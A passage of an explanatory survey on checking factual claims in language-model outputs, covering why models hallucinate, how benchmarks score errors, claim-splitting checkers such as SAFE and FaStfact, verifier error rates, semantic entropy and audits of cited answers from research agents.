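# Checking factual claims in language-model outputs: methods, and the duties of users and application designers

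## What a factual claim is, and what it takes to check one

Fact-checking a language model's output means comparing its claims with evidence from outside the text that could show them to be wrong. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce more writing like it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do search summaries, customer-service assistants and research tools for lawyers. These products produce equally fluent prose whether their claims are true or false, so a reader cannot tell which claims are true by their tone. Checking claims by hand is so laborious that a research field has developed to automate it. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use language models to check claims.

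Some of what a chatbot writes leaves nothing to check. Suppose someone planning a trip asks about the Eiffel Tower and gets this invented reply:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 324 metres tall. It is the most beautiful structure in Paris. It changed the way people think about cities. Queues are shorter in the evening.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false and that somebody could check. The opening sentence contains two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong. This is why people who check long answers first split them into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each. The remark about beauty is an opinion, so no record can settle it, though a survey could settle "most Parisians find the tower beautiful". The remark about cities sounds like a fact but is too vague to check, because it is unclear which people it refers to and what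 would count as a change. The advice about queues is a borderline case. It becomes a claim once someone specifies the season and the hour and finds figures for waiting times.

Of the two clear claims, the date is right, but the height has been wrong since March 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower to 330 metres.

### Four questions about a citation

Many products cite a source for each statement, meaning a document, record or dataset that a reader can check the claim against. A citation raises four separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it is on the topic, whether it supports the claim (states or clearly implies it), and whether the claim is true. Readers can easily mistake a yes to one of these questions for a yes to all of them.

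The chatbot might cite any of several sources for the claim that the tower is 324 metres tall. If it cites a guidebook that nobody ever published, the citation is fabricated and fails at once. A real history of the Statue of Liberty, whose iron frame Gustave Eiffel designed, is about something else. A real article on repainting the tower is on topic, but it doesn't support the claim if it never mentions the height. A visitor leaflet from 2021 that gives the height as 324 metres exists, is on topic and supports the claim, but the claim is false today.

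Nor does a bad citation make a claim false. A chatbot could give the correct 330 metres and credit it to the imaginary guidebook.

The four questions also take different amounts of work to answer. A program can search a catalogue and show in seconds whether a book exists. A title or abstract usually shows the topic. To judge whether the source supports the claim, someone has to find and read the relevant passage or use a verifier, a program (often itself a language model) that makes this judgment. Judging whether the claim is true takes the most work, because it means looking beyond the cited source and deciding which of several sources is right or current. A product whose links all work has therefore passed only the easiest of the four tests.

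### Why models state falsehoods

People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, but the definition varies between studies. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for plausible but false statements. The technical paper behind it, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), mentions another common definition, which is text with no basis in the training data or the prompt. If a chatbot copies the false figure of 324 metres from the old leaflet, it hallucinates under the first definition but not the second, because the figure has a basis in the leaflet.

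Kalai and colleagues trace the falsehoods to two stages of training. In the early stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text in which nobody has marked the sentences true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because the training text gives it many times. An obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary, and the model has then learned to answer with a date but not which date is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

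The paper turns this into a bound. Imagine using the model as a judge that calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and try the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, err_judge is the share of statements the judge misclassifies, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining tends to make δ small as well. So where no pattern helps the judge, the writer must err too. For arbitrary facts of this kind the floor is roughly the share that occurs exactly once in training: if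 that holds for 20% of birthdays, one should expect wrong answers on at least 20% of them.

The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and a system can avoid it. One that answers from a fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach models to do this because of how they are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

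A score that counts only right answers ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above its later gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. Both models are now old. By OpenAI's own figures, on a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so if a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1−*p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.9. Tests that don't penalise wrong answers do reward guessing, but this half of the paper seems weaker than the theorem as an explanation, since developers choose which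 scores to try to improve and could always have penalised wrong answers in their own training.

### Current error rates, and what they leave out

Some tests now penalise wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0, and the test does not penalise declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026 the top score on *AA-Omniscience* was 44, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company has since dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 still reached 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in December 2026.

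Fable 5.2 answers 79% of those questions correctly. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, it answers about 12% incorrectly and gives partial answers or refuses on the remaining 9% or so.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon do best, at 4%. The name can mislead, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, rather than by all questions. The two Gemini models therefore answer at most 4 questions in 100 wrongly, whatever their accuracy. The figures above imply that Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. The next-best rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which suggests that declining often is enough to do well on this measure. A buyer who wants to know how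 often a product will be wrong needs both the accuracy and the rate.

These percentages do not carry over directly to everyday use. Test makers tend to pick questions that are hard, which raises error rates, and that have one short answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes Google's 1,000-question revision of an OpenAI test, in which 76% of the answers are a date, a person, a number or a place. The original questions were difficult for GPT-4, an older model. A single model can also have different error rates on different tasks. Google DeepMind's (2025) test suite separately scores answers from memory, answers from web search and answers about images, and models did worst on images.

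Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found other gaps by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, some gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four, and in a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers. Twenty-two questions are too few to establish an error rate, but the results show kinds of error that a test misses when it asks only for a single name or date.

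### The arithmetic of long answers

A page of medical advice or a research summary may contain 30 claims. If each has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 99% per claim, it rises to 74%. For a 95% chance that the page has no errors, each claim must have a 99.83% chance of being right.

The assumption that a model's errors are independent is doubtful. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 tries at a family right (four at each prompt) only 52% to 72% of the time, but they did so 80.5% to 92.4% of the time. This means the errors are concentrated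 in a few tasks that a model fails repeatedly. Most of these tasks test perception and simple reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a page of factual claims. Some clustering seems likely there too, because 30 claims about one obscure person all draw on the same small amount of training text.

Errors can cluster in a few answers without changing the average of 0.6 errors per 30 claims. Suppose only one answer in ten contains errors, and six of its 30 claims are wrong. Then 90% of answers have no errors, compared with 55% if errors were independent. A reader who finds one error in an answer therefore has good reason to check every other claim in it.

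### When a check pays

Checking all 30 claims properly could take longer than writing the page from scratch. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives a rule for choosing among them. A check pays when

*chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check.*

Suppose the oven temperature in a cake recipe has a 2% chance of being wrong, checking a second recipe would catch the mistake nine times in ten, and a ruined cake wastes $5 of ingredients. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $5, or 9 cents. If it takes two minutes and the cook values an hour at $15, it costs 50 cents, so the cook is better off skipping it.

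If a parent instead asks how much of a liquid medicine to give a child, the loss is a $5,000 hospital stay. With everything else the same, spending two minutes reading the label on the bottle is worth $90.

The rule also gives the error rate above which a claim is worth checking, which is about one in nine for the cake and one in 9,000 for the dose. No factual benchmark comes close to showing that a model is reliable enough to leave the dose unchecked. Better models will therefore make many checks unnecessary, but checks on doses will be needed longest.

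The rule applies to each claim separately. In an otherwise harmless recipe, the boiling time for dried kidney beans deserves a check because the beans are poisonous when undercooked. The chance of finding an error also depends on the method. Asking a second chatbot is quick, but models trained on much the same text can share a mistake. The check also has to come while the reader can still avoid the loss, so it is worth much less after a child has swallowed the medicine.

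### Who can check what

No single party knows all the terms in that rule. Kalai and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss how heavily a test should penalise errors. Ideally, the penalty would match the likely harm, but the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it.

In the medicine example, the model developer is the company that trained the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It can test the model on thousands of dosing questions, measure how often the answers are wrong and change the training. It does not know that a parent is asking tonight, or what the child weighs. Outsiders can check the developer's figures only to a limited extent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed some of the model's evaluation results after launch. Independent testers can ask a public model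 their own questions, but these will rarely match what a particular product is for.

The application designer is whoever builds a product on top of the model, such as a pharmacy chain with an assistant on its website. The chain knows that customers will ask about doses. It can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents, here leaflets the chain has chosen, and the model writes its answer from them. It can also run a verifier on each answer before anyone reads it, and keep a record of the mistakes that customers report. It can test the whole product on the kinds of questions its customers ask, which the model's developer cannot do for every business that buys access.

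The parent, as the user, sees one answer and no error rate. But the parent has the bottle and knows the child's weight and what other medicines the child is taking. Whether the answer is right for this child may depend on those facts, and neither company has them unless the parent types them in.

The child is a third party who bears the harm without having used the product or seen the answer, and who cannot check anything. The loss in the rule can therefore fall on someone other than the person who would do the checking. A parent will usually count a child's loss as their own. But a company that saves money by not checking, while strangers bear the losses, has a reason to check too little unless the law or its customers make it pay.

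## Checking a long answer claim by claim: SAFE and its successors

A company has less reason to skip checks when they are cheap, and programs can now do much of the checking. Most of these programs split a long answer into atomic claims, look for evidence on each one, and count how many claims the evidence supports.

Min, Krishna and colleagues set the pattern for later methods in 2023 with *FActScore*, which they tested on biographies written by language models. One model splits a biography into atomic claims. A search then retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and another model labels each claim true or false based on those passages. The score is the percentage of claims that are found to be supported. The method works only for subjects that Wikipedia covers. The score also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out, so a biography of one correct sentence can score 100%.

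### SAFE, step by step

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to any subject in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their program, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. Suppose someone asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the answer includes the sentence "Gustave Eiffel's company built it, and it is 324 metres tall." SAFE handles it in six steps:

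1. A language model splits the sentence into "Gustave Eiffel's company built it" and "it is 324 metres tall".
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. Here it replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower", because a search for "it is 324 metres tall" could bring up anything.
3. The model drops claims that have no bearing on the question. It might drop the one about the builder.
4. For each remaining claim, the model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query in the light of them, up to five times.
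5. The model reads everything the searches found and labels the claim supported or not supported.
6. A program adds up the labels for the whole answer.

Checking claims this way takes a lot of computing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls for each relevant claim: two to rewrite it and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to search Google and one to reach a verdict. An answer with 30 relevant claims can therefore take up to 390 calls, not counting those needed to split it into claims.

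SAFE still cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotators. Wei and colleagues ran it on about 16,000 claims that annotators had already labelled for FActScore, and it gave the same label for 72% of them. The researchers then rechecked a random sample of 100 disputed claims and sided with SAFE on 76. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would have been about 93% (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). SAFE had some advantage, though, because it could search the whole web while the annotators had worked from Wikipedia.

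### Precision, recall up to K and F1@K

SAFE's designers also wanted a score that would penalise an answer for saying too little. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, set out the definitions compactly. If an answer contains *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

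*P* is precision, the share of claims that are supported. *R_K* is recall up to *K*, where *K* is the number of supported claims a full answer should contain. F1@K combines the two and is low if either is low. It is zero when no claim is supported.

If an answer has 30 claims, 24 of them supported, and *K* is 64, precision is 24/30, or 0.80, and recall is 24/64, or 0.375. F1@64 is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.375 / 1.175, or about 0.51.

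The score depends heavily on *K*, which the evaluator has to choose. With *K* at 30, the same answer scores 0.80. A high *K* also favours long answers. An answer with 64 supported claims out of 100 has 36 unsupported claims instead of 6, yet it scores 0.78 at *K* = 64 because its recall is perfect. That may be reasonable for comparing how much correct information different models provide, but someone about to act on an answer needs to know its precision and, even more, which claims failed.

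Repeating claims also raises the score. If the splitter listed each of the 30 claims twice, precision would stay at 0.80 but recall would double to 0.75, raising the score from 0.51 to 0.77 even though the answer had not changed.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, object to both features. They add that researchers commonly set *K* by counting the claims that the checker itself extracts from sample answers, so a splitter that produces too many claims also shifts the yardstick. In their version, human annotators count the claims that a checker should extract from each answer, *K′*, and recall becomes

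$$R_{K'} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\gamma\,|S - K'|}}$$

where γ sets how quickly the penalty grows. Recall now falls whether *S* is above or below *K′*, so duplicates no longer help. But the new formula gives up what recall was for. Because *K′* comes from the answer itself, an answer with only two claims, both supported, gets full marks, just as it would under FActScore.

### When splitting makes checking worse

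Scores of this kind are only as reliable as the list of claims behind them. Wan and colleagues checked SAFE's list for one 19-sentence answer and found fault with 39 of the 57 claims. A single answer proves little, but their examples show what mistakes to look for. From a passage on theories of knowledge, SAFE produced "A priori knowledge is justified using logic" and "A priori knowledge is based on logic" as separate claims. It also produced "The implications are significant", which no search could settle. Its relevance step discarded the passage's definition of a priori knowledge.

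Splitting can reduce accuracy even when its errors are less severe. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, had verifiers judge 382 claims from Wikipedia, both whole and in pieces. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck, a small model built for verification, scored 80.0% on whole claims. Its score fell to 71.1% when FActScore's method first split each claim into about four pieces, and to 74.7% with VeriScore, a 2024 method that tries to extract only checkable claims. AlignScore, a weaker verifier, improved slightly with FActScore's splitting, from 54.8% to 56.9%.

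Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but each split can distort the meaning, and each extra search can bring back something misleading. In their notation, the gain from splitting is

$$\Delta = A(k_d)\,(1 - E) \;-\; A(k_o)\,(1 - e_r)$$

where *A* is the verifier's accuracy at a given level of complexity, *k_o* is the complexity of the original text, *k_d* that of the pieces, *e_r* the chance that one search misleads, and *E* the combined error from splitting and from all the searches. Suppose *e_r* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A strong verifier whose accuracy rises from 85% on whole claims to 88% on pieces ends up worse off, at 75% instead of 81%. A weak verifier that goes from 60% to 75% ends up better off, at 64% instead of 57%.

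By the same reasoning, splitting should help more with long texts, and the experiments partly support this. When the researchers lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences before them, MiniCheck did slightly better with splitting than without. In another test, they varied the length of the text and the number of pieces, and the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences. Having GPT-4o review and correct the split also helped. On one set of ChatGPT answers, this raised the balanced accuracy of checks based on FActScore's splits from 57.9% to 67.0%.

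Stronger verifiers therefore weaken the case for splitting an answer into the smallest possible claims. An answer with 30 claims still needs dividing, if only to show readers where the problems are, but splitting it into sentences is often enough.

### Claims that lose their context

A claim can also change meaning when it is taken out of its paragraph. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, give the example of a false biography in which Quentin Tarantino was born in 1902 and became one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence about his influence gives "He was a director", "He was highly influential in the field of directing" and "He worked in 1930s cinema". Only the last is false. If a model then adds context so that each claim stands alone, all three become false statements about a 1930s director, and one mistake is counted three times.

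The way a checking procedure handles context has a large effect on the score. Wanner and colleagues tried several procedures on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The average score was 33.0% for claims without added context and 46.0% when each claim was rewritten to stand alone. The highest average from any procedure was 61.5%. A factuality score from one company therefore can't be compared with another company's unless both handled context in the same way.

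DnDScore gives the verifier two versions of each claim, one bare and one with context, and asks for a verdict only on the bare one. Adding the context changed 17% of the verdicts reached from bare claims alone, almost always from false to true. For example, the verifier judged "She has appeared in several television series" false until it was told that "she" was Susan Sarandon. The method seems sensible, but the scores alone cannot show which procedure is most accurate, and the case for DnDScore rests mainly on examples like this one.

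A claim can seem complete by itself and still lack context needed to check it correctly. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulations. If the claim is recorded as "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might show Smith opposing regulation of health care, and the checker would then mark a correct sentence false. Metropolitansky and Larson propose adding all the available context to a claim and checking it again. If the verdict changes, the original claim lacked context that mattered.

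### Claims nobody can check

A fact-checking system should discard opinions and vague remarks before it searches for evidence. To test whether this happens, Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators, including one of the paper's authors, label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers. The annotators found at least one checkable claim in 63% of the sentences.

SAFE extracted claims from almost every sentence, including 93.5% of those in which the annotators had found nothing to check. Its instructions did not cover such sentences. VeriScore extracted claims from only 2% of the uncheckable sentences, but it also extracted none from 32% of the checkable ones. Both errors distort the score. A remark such as "the implications are significant" may count as unsupported because no source settles it, or as supported because an article uses similar words. A claim that the splitter misses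 is never checked, and the score does not show the omission.

Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson propose, works in three stages. A model first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity, and finally splits what remains into separate claims. Their example of ambiguity is a sentence crediting AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. If the surrounding text shows which meaning is intended, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make it clear. Otherwise, it sets the sentence aside instead of picking a meaning.

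Claimify extracted claims from about 12% of the uncheckable sentences and missed 6% of the checkable ones. It correctly classified 91.8% of sentences as checkable or uncheckable, against 79.0% for VeriScore and 65.0% for SAFE. Its lead in preserving context was much smaller, with about 80.5% of its claims passing the added-context test, compared with 78% to 79% for the other methods. Depending on the model, it set aside up to 5.4% of sentences as impossible to interpret. A product that uses Claimify should mark those sentences as unchecked, because readers would otherwise assume they had passed.

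### Too little evidence, or too much

Many checkers read only the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. Wan and colleagues found that these averaged about 24 words, while the pages behind them averaged about 7,000. They tested the false claim "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015". The snippets contained scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and VeriScore labeled the claim as lacking enough evidence. FaStfact opened the pages and found a table in which sales rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. It rejected the claim because yearly growth ranged from 59% down to 14%, rather than being 27% every year. The claim is also false if "annually" refers to the average, since the compound rate was about 37% a year.

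Reading whole pages does not always help, however. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared snippets with passages from full pages, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Balanced accuracy was 55.3% with ten snippets and 51.1% with passages from five pages, perhaps because the longer text contained more irrelevant material. A second, narrower search made a much bigger difference. When the program picked out the uncertain part of a sentence, rewrote it as a new claim and searched again, balanced accuracy with snippets rose to 70.5%, and the program caught 52% of unsupported sentences, up from 16%. For a developer with a limited budget, a second search on the doubtful parts looks more worthwhile than longer documents for every claim.

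### Cheaper and better checkers

FaStfact is also designed to cut the cost of checking. It extracts claims from long stretches of text instead of single sentences, and the same model predicts whether each claim is true. If the model assigns its prediction a high enough probability, the program accepts the prediction without searching. On average, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens (short pieces of words, the unit in which model use is priced) per answer, compared with about 49,600 for SAFE.

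FaStfact's average score was also very close to the human annotators' average, 0.780 against 0.792, while SAFE's was 0.960. The averages make FaStfact look closer to the annotators than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On biographies FaStfact scored 0.677 against the annotators' 0.522, but on a set of open-ended questions and essays it scored 0.774 against their 0.889. The annotators also worked by correcting FaStfact's own output, which may have made their claim lists more similar to FaStfact's.

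Three methods from 2026 go further. EAVer uses one small model for the whole process, which Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,447 worked examples by Claude Opus 4.8. The model groups claims about the same person or event, and searches only when it is unsure of something in the group. It then writes a short memo of its findings, so that it can use the same evidence to check later claims. It made an average of 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE and 15.6 for the earlier method that used the fewest.

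Zheng and colleagues measured quality with macro-F1. Unlike F1@K, which grades an answer, macro-F1 grades the checker. It combines precision and recall for the label "supported", does the same for "unsupported", and averages the two results. EAVer scored 73.4 on one test set and 74.1 on another, which put it 2.9 and 4.7 points ahead of the best earlier method that used search. These gains are modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2 on the second set without searching. Zheng and colleagues did not test Opus with a search tool, so their results don't show whether a small specialised checker beats a large general model that can look things up.

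EAVer wrongly marked 42% of the unsupported claims in one set and 36% in the other as supported. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, did so for about 65%. EAVer was least accurate on claims about which it had moderate confidence. It judged 67% of those correctly, compared with 85% at high confidence and 80% at low confidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that partly familiar claims lead to broad searches. For example, a search to check whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 will find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to misread.

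ElementCheck keeps sentences whole where it can. It maps which people, things and dates in a sentence have a stated connection, and if the map is compact, the verifier judges the sentence in one go. If the map is spread out or falls into separate parts, the verifier judges each connection and searches again on the doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues ran it against older methods, all using GPT-4o-mini except where a method has its own trained model:

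| Method | Sentences that received a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those | Searches per answer | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96% | 53.5% | 94 | 59,000 |
| VeriScore | 74% | 64.5% | 34 | 31,000 |
| FaStfact | 44% | 59.1% | 5 | 23,000 |
| ElementCheck | 81% | 64.8% | 21 | 25,000 |

The accuracy figures are averages over three test sets, and the costs come from one of them. SAFE's 53.5% is barely better than guessing and far below the 93% that its original results implied. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues gave it one search per claim instead of five. The measure also contributes to the gap, because most claims in these answers are true, so a checker that approves nearly everything will agree with human annotators most of the time and still catch few errors.

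ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore here comes mostly from covering more sentences. On the sentences that both methods covered in one test set, they were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. ElementCheck was 5 points better when the task also required separating claims that the evidence contradicts from those for which evidence is lacking. Its lead grew with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, where its balanced accuracy multiplied by coverage was 65.9%, against 54.1% for VeriScore.

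Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, improve the splitter instead. They trained a small model first on splits by a much larger one and then by trial and error, rewarding it when its claims were well formed and when they led the verifier, a version of MiniCheck, to the right verdict. Macro-F1 averaged 71.8 over six tests with the trained splitter, compared with 69.8 with VeriScore's splits and 65.5 with FActScore's. The trained splitter also produced about 8 claims per text, compared with FActScore's 23, so checking them takes roughly two-thirds fewer searches.

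Training the splitter improved results only on short passages from biographies. On the two sets of complete chatbot answers, balanced accuracy was only about 56%, and the trained splitter did no better than the same model given the same instructions but no training. When Magomere and colleagues paired the trained splitter with a verifier it had not trained with, the overall results were worse. A company that changes its verifier may therefore need to retrain the splitter.

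A model can also use a checker's findings to rewrite an answer. FactCorrector, by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, gives the model the failed claims and the evidence about them. In one of their examples, precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93. But the same program supplies the corrections and grades the rewritten answers, so any mistake it makes consistently will count as an improvement.

### What a verifier's own errors do to the score

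All these methods depend on the verifier, and a product that checks every answer needs one that is cheap to run. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built MiniCheck for this purpose. They trained small models on examples GPT-4 had generated, and reported that the best of them matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the document is to support the claim. It does not search for documents or check whether the one it is given is correct.

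To judge a whole answer, a program has to combine these numbers. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply, and count the answer as supported if the result is above 0.5. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, so the answer fails. But 29 scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.71, so the answer passes despite containing a claim that the verifier rated as probably unsupported. This is a good reason to report a verdict for each claim.

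The test sets used to compare verifiers contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined examples from 14 test sets and found that about 16% were ambiguous or mislabeled. These examples were enough to change which verifiers ranked highest. Leads of two or three points, like some of those above, are therefore weak grounds for choosing one verifier over another.

Even a fairly good verifier gives a misleading picture when most claims are true. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, of which 3 are false. The verifier catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average, the result is:

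| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| True claims | 2.7 | 24.3 | 27 |
| All claims | 5.1 | 24.9 | 30 |

The verifier flags about five claims, of which 47% are actually false. It marks 83% of the claims as supported, although 90% are true. A reader who checks the five flagged claims will still find 80% of the errors, with about a sixth of the work of checking every claim. Automatically deleting every flagged claim would be a mistake, because it would remove more true claims than false ones.

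A company that has measured its verifier's error rates can correct the overall score. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If *p* is the actual share of true claims and *q* is the share the verifier reports, then *q* = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*q* − 0.2)/0.7. For *q* = 0.83, *p* is 0.90. The correction fixes the overall score but can't identify which individual flags are correct.

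False alarms make up a larger share of the flags as models improve. If only one claim in 100 is false, the same verifier raises about 11 flags per 100 claims, and roughly one flag in 13 is correct. Readers who see that many false alarms will probably stop checking the flags. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic, since EAVer caught about 60% in the tests above.

### Checks that use no source

When no source covers a question, or a search would take too long, a program can estimate the model's uncertainty instead. FaStfact does a version of this by reading the probability that the model assigns to its own label. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It relies on the idea that a model's made-up answers tend to differ each time the question is asked.

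The program puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the wording of the answers, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931" count as one answer. If *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened. Of ten answers, five give 1931, three give 1934 and two give 1929. Then

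$$SE = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

If all ten answers had agreed, the result would have been 0, and ten different years would have given ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer picks a cut-off by trying the method on questions with known answers. When a result is above the cut-off, the product warns the user or declines to answer. A value of 1.03 means that the model's answer depends a good deal on chance, though 1931 could still be correct.

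For a long answer, the program first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then asks the model each question repeatedly. This check needs no source, but with 30 claims, one question per claim and ten answers per question, the model has to generate 300 extra answers.

Semantic entropy would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats. A model that learned the old height of the Eiffel Tower may answer 324 metres all ten times it is asked. The answers then form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the answer were correct. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim only at errors that vary from one try to the next. The limit may matter more as models improve, if the errors that remain are mostly ones they make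 every time, as Kelly and colleagues found on elementary tasks. More sampling would not expose the Eiffel Tower error, so a checker needs a source from after March 2022, when a new antenna made the tower taller.

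## Checking whether citations support the text: a test of research agents

In a deep research agent, a language model runs many searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with links to sources beside its claims. Anyone checking the report no longer has to search for evidence, but still has to open each cited page to see whether it supports the claim.

### Earlier audits of cited answers

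*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports one of the first large audits of this kind. The researchers put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), and 34 annotators judged the results. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

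The annotators also considered whether the pages cited for a sentence supported it together. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, so Liu and colleagues counted both citations as correct.

Answers that the annotators found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately, but often copied text that didn't help answer the question.

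Medical answers had similar problems two years later. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program, SourceCheckup, and ran it on seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements were spread at random, about half of two-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7² = 0.49), and fewer of the longer ones. If answers typically had more than two statements, the unsupported statements must therefore have been concentrated in some of the answers.

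### From a report to three scores

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, brought the test to deep research agents. Working at the consultancy PwC, they ran 14 models on what they describe as 130 research questions from two public test sets. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The agent searches the web and writes a report in Markdown, a plain-text format in which links have a fixed form.
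2. A parser, an ordinary program with no language model in it, splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its links. A link at the end of a passage also goes with every earlier sentence there that has no link of its own.
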